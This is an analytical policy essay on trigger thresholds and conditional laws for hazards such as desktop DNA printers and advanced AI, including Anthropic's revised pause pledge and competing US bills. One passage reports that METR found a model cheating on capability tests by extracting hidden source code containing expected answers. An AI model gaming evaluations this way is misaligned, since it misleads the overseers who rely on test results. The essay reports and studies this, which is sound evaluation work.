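How much evidence officials should demand depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and B the net gain from acting in time if the hazard is real. Acting brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

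Suppose that halting sales of a desktop DNA printer for six months would cost $1 billion if the suspected danger were not real, and bring a net gain of $19 billion if it were. Officials should halt sales once they think the danger is more than 5% likely to be real. By the same calculation, a reporting duty that would cost $10 million or gain $990 million is worth imposing above 1%, and a permanent ban that would cost $20 billion or gain $20 billion is worth imposing above 50%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why one indicator can sensibly have several trigger levels, with cheap responses starting early and expensive ones late.

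Low thresholds produce many false alarms. Suppose one suspect printer in a hundred is truly dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous printers but also 10% of harmless ones. A printer that fails the test then has a one-in-twelve chance (about 8%) of being dangerous. That is high enough that officials should halt sales, even though eleven in twelve such halts will turn out to be unnecessary. If a second, equally accurate test with independent errors also flags the printer, the probability rises to 45%, which is still too low for a permanent ban.

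The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but if a second test takes a week and the danger is growing slowly, officials may do better to wait for the result. Repeated false alarms may also make people less willing to obey, which would raise the true value of C. A legislature can reduce C by compensating sellers for halts that prove mistaken.

### How early to set the level

The second formula deals with delay. Suppose an indicator doubles every D months and the lead time is L months. If officials act when the indicator stands at T, it will have reached T × 2^(L/D) by the time the protection works. To keep that below the critical level K, where serious harm becomes likely, the trigger has to satisfy:

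T ≤ K × 2^(−L/D)

If an indicator doubles every four months and a protection has a lead time of twelve, the indicator will double three times before the protection takes effect, so the trigger can be no higher than one eighth of the critical level. The lead time includes every delay. Officials might need three months to confirm a reading, one to declare it and eight to open a licensing office, and an indicator published only quarterly can add another three.

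The lead time is much longer if the legislature starts writing the law only when the trigger is met. Over sixty months the indicator doubles fifteen times, so the trigger has to be set at about 1/33,000 of the critical level. Suppose DNA printers become critically dangerous once buyers own 33,000 of them. A government that had planned its law and licensing office in advance could wait until buyers owned about 4,100. A government that still had to write the law would need to start when somebody bought the first one, with almost no evidence that the printers would spread. Sixty months is a realistic delay, since the EU took more than six years to go from evaluating its first Electronic Money Directive to the deadline for applying the replacement. Legislators therefore have to enact the response before the indicator reaches its trigger.

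The result is sensitive to the doubling time. If officials set the trigger at one eighth of the full level because they expect the indicator to double every four months, but it doubles every three, they have nine months instead of twelve before it reaches the full level. AI-accelerated science could cause this error by speeding up research and shortening the doubling time after the law has fixed the trigger. The cautious choice is to assume the shortest plausible doubling time, or to write the trigger into law as a formula and let officials update the doubling time.

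Some hazards do not grow steadily. A laboratory may produce a working virus on its first attempt with a new kind of machine, with no doubling beforehand. The trigger for these hazards has to be an earlier event, such as the machine assembling a harmless genome half as long.

### Who measures and who declares

Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking when an indicator can first be measured, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. They warn that if companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, nearly all may conclude that it does not, and cite earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

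Outside evaluators need rights as well as skill. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning. If a law depended on such a study, an official or judge would need to see the full evidence in private.

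The body that decides whether a trigger has been met may not want to act on it. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examines six cases in which agencies managing American federal lands and wildlife had promised specific action if monitoring showed a specific change. The triggers could work like traffic lights, with green allowing more development. Yellow meant that a protected resource was suffering and the agency should do more to protect it or slow drilling and logging. Red marked a legal limit that nobody could cross.

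Schultz and Nie found that outsiders often could not enforce either the promised monitoring or the promised action. They attribute this partly to agencies' habit of seeking as much discretion as possible, and they found that the hardest question was where to set the triggers. Most of the plans were contingency plans that told managers what to change but did not help them learn why things had gone wrong. The article covers only a few cases in one field, but the same weakness could appear in any law that lets officials choose whether to monitor. Schultz and Nie think agencies can design enforceable triggers. A legislature could help by writing that an agency "must" act, setting a date, and giving outsiders the right to sue if it does not. It could also treat a missing measurement as a trigger met, so that an agency gains nothing by failing to measure.

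Austin, Texas, had a good indicator but too little power. In 2020 the city adopted a five-stage Covid alert system that University of Texas modellers had helped to design. Its main indicator was the seven-day average of Covid hospital admissions in the area. Admissions depended less on how many people took tests than case counts did, and they rose before intensive care wards filled. The modellers used simulations to look for trigger levels that would protect those wards with the least time under strict measures.

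Austin reached the highest alert stage in late December 2020. City and county leaders then ordered restaurants to stop late-night dine-in service over the New Year weekend, but the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order because it conflicted with the governor's rules. In January the city opened overflow beds in its convention centre. It is hard to estimate how many infections the alerts prevented, since people were also reacting to the news and to state orders. The case shows that a city can read its indicator correctly and still be unable to impose the response, so a law that creates a trigger should specify which level of government has the final say.

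### Automatic effect and switching off

A trigger can put a rule into effect automatically or only alert the legislature. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, calls the first an automatic-adjustment mechanism and the second an alarm bell. He favours greater use of automatic mechanisms because the US Congress often fails to update laws when circumstances change. Its 1983 reform of Social Security, the public pension system, was supposed to keep the system solvent for at least 75 years. By the time Kamin wrote, forecasters expected it to remain solvent for fewer than 20 more years, and Congress had not responded.

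Automatic rules also can't respond to every kind of new information. Kamin's example is a carbon market that issues extra permits when prices run higher than expected. A formula can do that, but it cannot account for new research on how strongly the climate reacts to emissions. Many findings about dangerous technology are similarly hard to put into a formula. A court can read a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, but whether a printer works "without expert help" is a judgement. One compromise is for a named body to make the judgement, after which the rule takes effect in, say, thirty days unless the legislature votes to stop it. The case for automatic effect is strongest when the response is cheap and easy to reverse.

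A rule needs a different test for switching off than for switching on. If it starts and stops at the same reading, an indicator that hovers there will turn it on and off repeatedly. Drafters can require the indicator to fall well below the starting level, or to stay below it for a long period, before the rule ends. American bank law takes a similar approach. When a company that owns an undercapitalised bank guarantees the bank's recovery plan, the guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average in each of four consecutive quarters.

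Some indicators may never fall, because AI systems are unlikely to become less capable and people who own DNA printers will keep them. For those hazards, lifting the rule has to depend on evidence about the danger or a defence against it, such as the tests with mice that led NIH to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines. Otherwise, a false alarm could result in a permanent rule.

### Three indicators for AI

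Faster AI progress could come before faster progress in other sciences, so a government might watch AI itself for an early warning. The indicator lawmakers have used most is the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

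Training compute gives more warning than any other indicator because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about a ninth as many. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can replace some training with extra computation when the model runs, so an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. Thresholds based on training compute do not count this extra computation.

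The figure is also hard to check, because no regulator has an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but has no formula for them, and one proposal would raise it to 10^26. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as a quick first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. The Act already allows some of this. Regulators may consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a model below the threshold.

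In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an "intelligence explosion", for example when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. This would give warning of faster research in general, but not of a particular hazard, so it is a better trigger for general responses, such as hiring assessors, than for a ban on a product.

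But nobody has settled how to count the labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for AI companies to report such indicators publicly. It found that the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running models. Weighting the three kinds of work equally gives an average of 46%. Weighting them by researchers' time gives 59% if monitoring takes up 60% of that time and the others 20% each. Success rates are not the same as labour saved, but the choice of weights alone can move the average from below 50% to above it.

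Measuring the effect on progress avoids that problem, but the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around the twofold estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger set at a twofold acceleration would fall in the middle of that interval, so the estimate could not show whether the trigger had been met.

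### One model, three readings

METR also measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. If a legislature considers 1,000 hours critical (about six months of full-time work), then with a lead time of twelve months and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a trigger of 125 hours.

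In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 125 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
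| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Not met |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Met |

All three readings come from the same model and the same tests. METR considered none of them robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

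A law could require METR's standard method, but the government could then miss a real ability hidden by cheating. The law could also treat the trigger as met unless testers can show with 95% confidence that the horizon is below 125 hours. This is a sensible way to apply the first formula when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. The result would still depend on the method, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 40 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and 11,400 if testers exclude those attempts. The law therefore needs to give a person or panel the authority to choose between methods and a duty to explain the choice.

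In November METR released an updated set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that leading models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

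OpenAI's own work gives a much lower figure. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can handle, because test designers favour tasks with clear answers. The two indicators differ by roughly a factor of ten. At a doubling time of four months, that is more than a year of progress, or the entire lead time in the example. A government could use the lower figure to judge how much research AI does today and the higher one as an early warning, but it should decide which one the law means before only one of them reaches the threshold.

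### What to watch in biology and materials

None of these AI indicators would show that biology or materials science had sped up. AI can easily inflate the obvious statistics, such as papers, patents and predicted discoveries. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would have set off a trigger based on publications before anyone knew how many were correct. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The same week, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists who examined the data argued that none was new.

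Better indicators would measure what people have made or done. In biology, one candidate is how long a team with no special training, using the best available AI, needs to complete a harmless task as difficult as making a dangerous pathogen. Karnofsky calls tests of this kind "limit evals" and proposes them as the hardest in a series. If an AI model fails an easier test that it would have to pass first, nobody needs to run the hardest one. The task would stay the same from year to year, so assessors could compare results. But each trial would take months and require a good laboratory, and a laboratory that wanted to do harm would not volunteer how long it had taken.

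Another useful indicator is the number of different designs that customers order from DNA suppliers. It would show a surge in laboratory work but not the work's purpose, and it would miss customers who own DNA printers. Regulators could collect totals without seeing anyone's research. A surge should only prompt them to question suppliers, because a successful search for new medicines would look the same.

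For materials, officials could track the time from a substance's first synthesis to its sale by the tonne. If that time fell from fifteen years to two, a material could be in thousands of buildings before long-term safety studies had finished. The number of new substances that companies submit to regulators is easier to collect, but it would show a change later. Since illness may take decades to appear, the quantity in use should trigger the rule, which could require testing before production grows further.

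All these indicators need a baseline, because officials cannot tell that the pace of science has doubled unless they know what it was before. Normal variation from year to year could also hide a change or be mistaken for one. A government could start collecting the figures now, at little cost, and set the trigger levels once it has several years of data. Until then it would have to rely on AI indicators and expert judgement, so it should limit itself to responses it can easily reverse.

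## Writing the response in advance: conditional laws and commitments

A trigger marks the point at which a hazard is close enough to act on. A conditional rule also specifies what must happen at that point, and the people who write it agree on this while the hazard is still hypothetical.

### What the trigger leaves out

In the hypothetical law on desktop DNA printers, the trigger is a named body's finding that a machine on sale can produce a complete viral genome without expert help. The legislature still has to write four things:

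- the consequence, for example that from sixty days after the finding nobody may sell such a machine to a buyer without a licence;
- the party bound, probably manufacturers and importers, because there are few of them and officials can find them;
- the penalty;
- an escape clause, which sets out who may suspend the rule, on what grounds and for how long.

The penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. If a manufacturer could earn $20 million by ignoring the licence requirement, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $80 million. The escape clause covers cases such as an epidemic in which hospitals urgently need printers. Without one, officials would have to either enforce a rule that had become harmful or ignore it, and ignoring it once would make it easier to ignore again.

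Laws of this kind already exist in tax and welfare. Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, cites American tax brackets that move with inflation and unemployment benefits that depend on a state's unemployment rate. She thinks Congress should use such laws more. Congress usually forces itself to act by setting an expiry date or threatening automatic spending cuts, which makes planning hard. But self-adjusting laws are hard to design because the drafters need so much information at the start. Kysar considers them most promising where someone can construct a numerical index, as with inflation, but no such index exists for the danger from new biology.

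A good index does not guarantee that a legislature will adopt the rule. During work on the 2017 tax bill, some lawmakers proposed that its tax cuts shrink automatically if the economy grew too slowly. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that this did not fit the chamber's rules.

### Agreeing on the response without agreeing on the forecast

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the main political argument for conditional rules. It discusses promises that once an AI model gains a particular dangerous capability, the developer will have particular protections ready, and will hold the model back until they are. People who expect the capability soon can support such a commitment because they think it will bring protection soon. People who expect the capability late or never can also support the commitment, because they think it will require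 little of them beyond some testing.

Suppose that over ten years a licensing scheme would cost R = $500 million and watching for the hazard would cost M = $10 million. If the hazard arrived and licensing started too late, the loss would be L = $10 billion. One legislator puts the probability p that the hazard will arrive at 80%, and another puts it at 5%. Starting the scheme now costs $500 million whatever happens. Under a conditional rule that starts licensing only if the hazard arrives, the first legislator expects to spend $410 million and the second $35 million, so both prefer the conditional rule.

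This holds only if the trigger works in time. Let q be the probability that licensing starts too late when the hazard does arrive. The conditional rule is then the cheaper choice when:

M + pR + pqL < R

The sceptic should accept the conditional rule unless the chance of a late start is above 93%, whereas the worried legislator should reject it if that chance is above about 1.1%. Judging by these hypothetical figures, two people can agree on the response and still disagree sharply about how reliable the trigger must be. Anyone who takes the hazard seriously should therefore bargain hardest over who reads the indicator and what happens when the reading is unclear.

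Companies benefit from knowing in advance what the law will require. Karnofsky describes a firm that expects its models to reach a threshold in a certain number of years and uses that forecast to decide how many security staff to hire. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its own next safety level.

The main argument against conditional rules is that people will dispute whether the condition has been met just when it matters. Letting novices try to make a biological weapon, with and without an AI model, would settle whether the model can guide them, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Testers use safer substitutes, which Karnofsky acknowledges can mislead in both directions. A model that fails a test might pass with different instructions or better tools, and a model that passes may have memorised similar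 problems. He suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment applies when tests show that the capability is near. This gives more time, but a company that would lose sales can dispute whether a capability is near as easily as whether it is present.

### Laws that branch

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislatures to pass many conditional rules at once. He models them on the decision trees used in machine learning. If AI destroys jobs, one branch of the law would bring extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If AI creates jobs, another would bring better sick leave and smaller corporate subsidies. Besides triggers like these, he uses sliding scales, which tighten a rule gradually. For example, access to AI models for medical research could narrow as the models became better at helping someone design a weapon.

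He expects three benefits. Lawmakers could act before a problem grew too big to control, they would have to think through several possible futures, and AI companies would know how the law would change. He also says legislators could amend the rules whenever technology or society changed. That flexibility makes the law less predictable, since a company can't rely on a conditional rule that the next legislature may remove.

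Designing the law is a bigger difficulty. A law that responds to ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and drafters would have to check that the branches do not conflict. Cause is also hard to establish. If unemployment rises during a recession, somebody has to decide how much of the rise is due to AI, unless the law responds to unemployment whatever its cause. Ignoring the cause is simpler and probably better, because an unemployed person needs help either way. For most dangerous technologies, a branching law would be more manageable if it covered one product and two or three conditions.

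### Duties that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two lawyers who usually disagree about AI regulation, make a narrower proposal in *AI Will Automate Compliance*. They suggest that a safety law could take effect once AI has made it cheap to obey. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit to the law in advance.

The sample clause would ban exports of AI models with certain risky capabilities, starting one month after the US secretary of commerce determined that an automated system could identify the models covered. The system would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%, cost at most $10,000 per check, be available to every firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could review. The price limit protects small firms, because fixed compliance costs burden them more than large firms.

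O'Keefe and Frazier argue that this arrangement reduces the risk of regulating too early or too late. An AI system that can do compliance work cheaply must be fairly advanced, and systems that cannot do it yet probably pose less risk. They limit the claim to risks that grow with general ability and accept that some dangers may come earlier. They also note that their clause does not force the secretary to make the determination, so a government that disliked the law could put it off for years.

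Some of the sample figures would also need revising. If only one model in a thousand fell under the ban, a system with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about ten harmless models for every dangerous one it caught. The human review would then matter a great deal, and would add to the cost.

The idea fits some hazards outside AI. A legislature could require every company that sells made-to-order DNA to screen its orders once software can do it accurately for a few cents per order. The idea fits toxic industrial materials poorly, because the price of toxicity testing is unrelated to how many people a material is poisoning. For such hazards, the law would need a second condition, such as a deadline for taking effect.

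### A company that rewrote its own promise

AI companies have run the longest trial of conditional commitments so far. By September 2024, according to Karnofsky, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have something similar by early 2025. OpenAI's framework sorted capabilities into four levels. The company would not sell a model that still scored "high" after it had added protections, and it would stop developing one that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind's framework was more flexible, since the company would choose protections case by case and might run extra tests instead of pausing if a protection was late.

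In 2023 Anthropic made one of the plainest commitments, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outgrew its safeguards. It withdrew that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The concern about competitors is reasonable and belongs in an escape clause. But companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead, so an exception this wide leaves little of the original promise. The uncertainty over thresholds is more worrying for anyone drafting a law, because Anthropic knew the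 models, ran the tests and had written the thresholds itself.

Skladany had already pointed out that such pledges do not cover every company, carry no penalty, and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. A September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted pause pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. It quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge without mentioning that the company had since withdrawn it.

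Some critics within the AI safety field go further, arguing that nobody worked out how to connect a test of a model's abilities to a government's power to act, and that the people who worked on these pledges should have pressed for rules that apply immediately, such as liability for harm. Another critic suggests imagining which warning signs a careful drafter would have chosen in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers, and then acting as if companies had signed a commitment based on those signs. He argues that, by this standard, the companies should already have paused.

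Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, replies that he always expected such commitments to work through public policy, and that voluntary pauses were never the main aim. His 2024 paper supports this. The first benefit it lists is testing and building agreement on a possible framework for regulation, and it describes enforcement by regulators as a possible later step. He concedes that there has been much less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, but says campaigns for an immediate pause have done worse. He also sees the influence of these commitments in California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, and in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

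This is a fair account of what he intended, though companies presented the pledges to the public as promises. The trial produced tests, job descriptions and wording that legislators have since borrowed. It also showed that a firm can remove the consequence when following through becomes expensive. A legislature can also repeal a law, but it has to vote in public, and the penalty remains until it does.

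### The EU's choice between a condition and a date

The European Union considered a conditional start for part of its AI Act and then rejected it. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards that would help companies comply were late. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the start of the duties depend on these standards and other supporting measures, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

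Under the proposal, duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting measures were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the delay would be twelve months and the latest date 2 August 2028. These latest dates, often called backstops, prevent the Commission from postponing the duties indefinitely. O'Keefe and Frazier identified the possibility of indefinite delay as a weakness in their own clause.

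The European Parliament and the member states kept the two backstop dates and dropped the condition. They hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable, a Parliament spokesperson said in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). Both institutions adopted the final text in June 2026, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing trade body Leaseurope. Without an agreement, the original duties would have started in August.

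The condition could only have made the duties start earlier. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 July, five months before the fixed date. Confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference. Legislators therefore gave up at most some months of earlier protection, and in return companies learned exactly when they had to be ready.

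That was probably a sensible exchange, but it is less relevant to other conditional rules than it might seem. The Commission's condition was whether the paperwork was ready, which does not affect how dangerous a hiring system is. Companies also could not control that condition and had no good way to predict it. When the condition is the danger itself, a fixed date may be years too early or too late. A manufacturer that tests its own DNA printers will also usually know before the regulator does that it is close to the threshold, so a conditional rule gives it some warning.

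### Anthropic's draft law

In autumn 2026, Anthropic was urging Congress to enact a conditional rule it had designed, known as the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, described the draft's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

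Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could not suspend the model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, and no other agency could intervene. The press reports mention no deadline for the department's request or the judge's decision. Without those deadlines, the 72-hour limit could be much less useful.

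Anthropic may have been thinking of June, when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A rule that requires a judge's order would make that harder. With a numerical threshold, companies would also know roughly where they stood, and officials could not stop a model on a vague suspicion.

Critics think the draft is too weak. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI companies could pay the evaluators who judge them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the payment could not depend on the result. That rule would help, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing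 bill in the House of Representatives. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In both texts, the word "imminent" causes a problem that a judge cannot solve. A protection that takes several months to put in place has to start while the danger is still months away, when it is hard to call the danger imminent. The condition suits a response that works within hours, such as switching off a model on the developer's own computers. If anyone has already downloaded the model, waiting until the danger is imminent is too late.

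### Stop first, then write the rules

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop the development of advanced AI immediately and let it resume once the government had a regulator with rules in place. This reverses the order of an ordinary conditional rule, which lets work continue until the danger appears. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields or could overpower humanity.

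The pause in the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train or modify the covered systems or release new ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The bill also provides for a "corporate death penalty," according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar.

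The reversal changes who benefits from delay. A slow evaluator or a reluctant department leaves the model in use under Anthropic's draft, while slow officials prolong the pause under the Sanders-Casar bill. Companies would therefore want the bill's regulator to open quickly. Supporters of this approach think a mistaken pause does much less harm than failing to prevent a catastrophe. But if a hostile president left posts in the department empty, or Congress refused to fund them, a temporary pause could last for years and stop useful work along with the dangerous work.

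A bill that Sanders had introduced in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), has the same structure but a vaguer condition for ending. Its moratorium would last until Congress enacted legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". People could argue for a long time about whether any particular law did that.

The table compares these arrangements by what happens if nobody makes the decision.

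| Arrangement | Condition | Who decides | Result if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Models outgrow the company's safeguards | Anthropic | Development continues |
| O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause | An accurate, cheap compliance tool exists | The commerce secretary | The duties never start |
| The Commission's 2025 proposal | Standards and other support are ready | The Commission | The duties start on the backstop date |
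| Anthropic's draft law | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An evaluator, then the Commerce Department, then a judge | The model stays in use |
| Sanders-Casar pause | A new department has its staff and rules | The government | The pause continues |

Drafters can choose the default to suit the hazard. If a mistaken halt would do little harm and a missed danger could be irreversible, the protection should start unless someone decides otherwise. A fixed date works better for a burdensome rule against a harm that develops slowly.

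### After the November elections

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Sanders-Casar bill, and nobody appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

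The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing when Republicans controlled Congress. The change of majority improves its chances, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors in the House, wants the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". But President Trump opposes strict AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance to pass lighter regulation that addresses the main concerns and leaves room for innovation.

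The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties and probably better prospects, but its authors have begun to disagree. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own duties in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Overriding state laws matters for conditional rules because a federal rule that takes effect only when a danger is imminent would do little in the meantime if it also removed state rules that already applied.

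### How far these rules reach beyond AI

All of the enforceable proposals regulate AI systems, so they cover a dangerous virus or chemical only where an AI model helps to make it. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, Casar says the bill would halt AI's "capacity to develop biochemical weapons". Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons but, as reported, leaves out chemical weapons and drone swarms. The EU's high-risk duties mostly apply to AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to AI inside regulated products.

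None of them would stop a laboratory that made a dangerous virus without AI. They would also do little about a virus that AI had already helped to design, because a court could suspend the model but not recall the design. Some of Skladany's ideas apply more directly to laboratories. For example, he suggests that, past a certain point, the law might forbid connecting AI models that design biological agents to robots that can make them. This rule would bind whoever ran the equipment, and inspectors could check compliance by visiting the laboratory.

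Legislators can still borrow the structure for other hazards. For DNA printers, they could adopt the independent evaluator and the 72-hour notice from Anthropic's draft but reverse its default, so that sales stop for thirty days after a notice unless a judge allows them to resume. The manufacturer could still contest the finding, but it would lose sales while it did, and the public would not be exposed.

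For a new industrial material, a legislature could use the Sanders-Casar logic on a much smaller scale. A producer could sell up to 1,000 tonnes a year from the start, and more only after completing long-term safety tests. The limit would work even if no official noticed a problem. But it would also delay wider use of a material that turned out to be harmless and useful, perhaps one that made batteries much cheaper. An escape clause could let the regulator raise the limit early for uses in which nobody breathes or touches the material.

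## Drafting rules for technologies nobody has described

The hypothetical law on desktop DNA printers covers only machines. If a company sold a kit of enzymes and tubes that did the same job, its lawyers would argue that the kit is not a machine. Legislators can't foresee every such product, but they can choose words that depend less on what the product looks like.

### Four ways to write one rule

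A rule can name a technique, a purpose, an effect or a required result. The table shows one rule about made-to-order DNA written in each of the four ways.

| What the rule names | Sample text | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique | Nobody may sell, without a licence, a machine that builds DNA with enzymes | Every enzyme-based printer, including harmless ones | Printers that use another chemistry |
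| A purpose | Nobody may make, keep or sell DNA in order to cause an epidemic | An attacker using any method | A careless student who means no harm |
| An effect | Nobody may sell, without a licence, anything that lets an untrained person make a virus that spreads between people | Machines, kits and services of any design | Toxins, and equipment that only experts can use |
| A required result | Anyone who sells a means of making DNA must ensure that customers cannot use it to make a listed dangerous sequence | Every seller, whatever safeguard it chooses | Unlisted sequences, and machines that people build from free designs |

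Suppose a company launches a printer that uses chemistry nobody had thought of when the law passed. The technique rule does not apply to it. The purpose rule applies only if somebody can show that the company or a customer wants to cause an epidemic. The effect rule applies once a test shows what the printer can do, and the required-result rule applies from the first sale.

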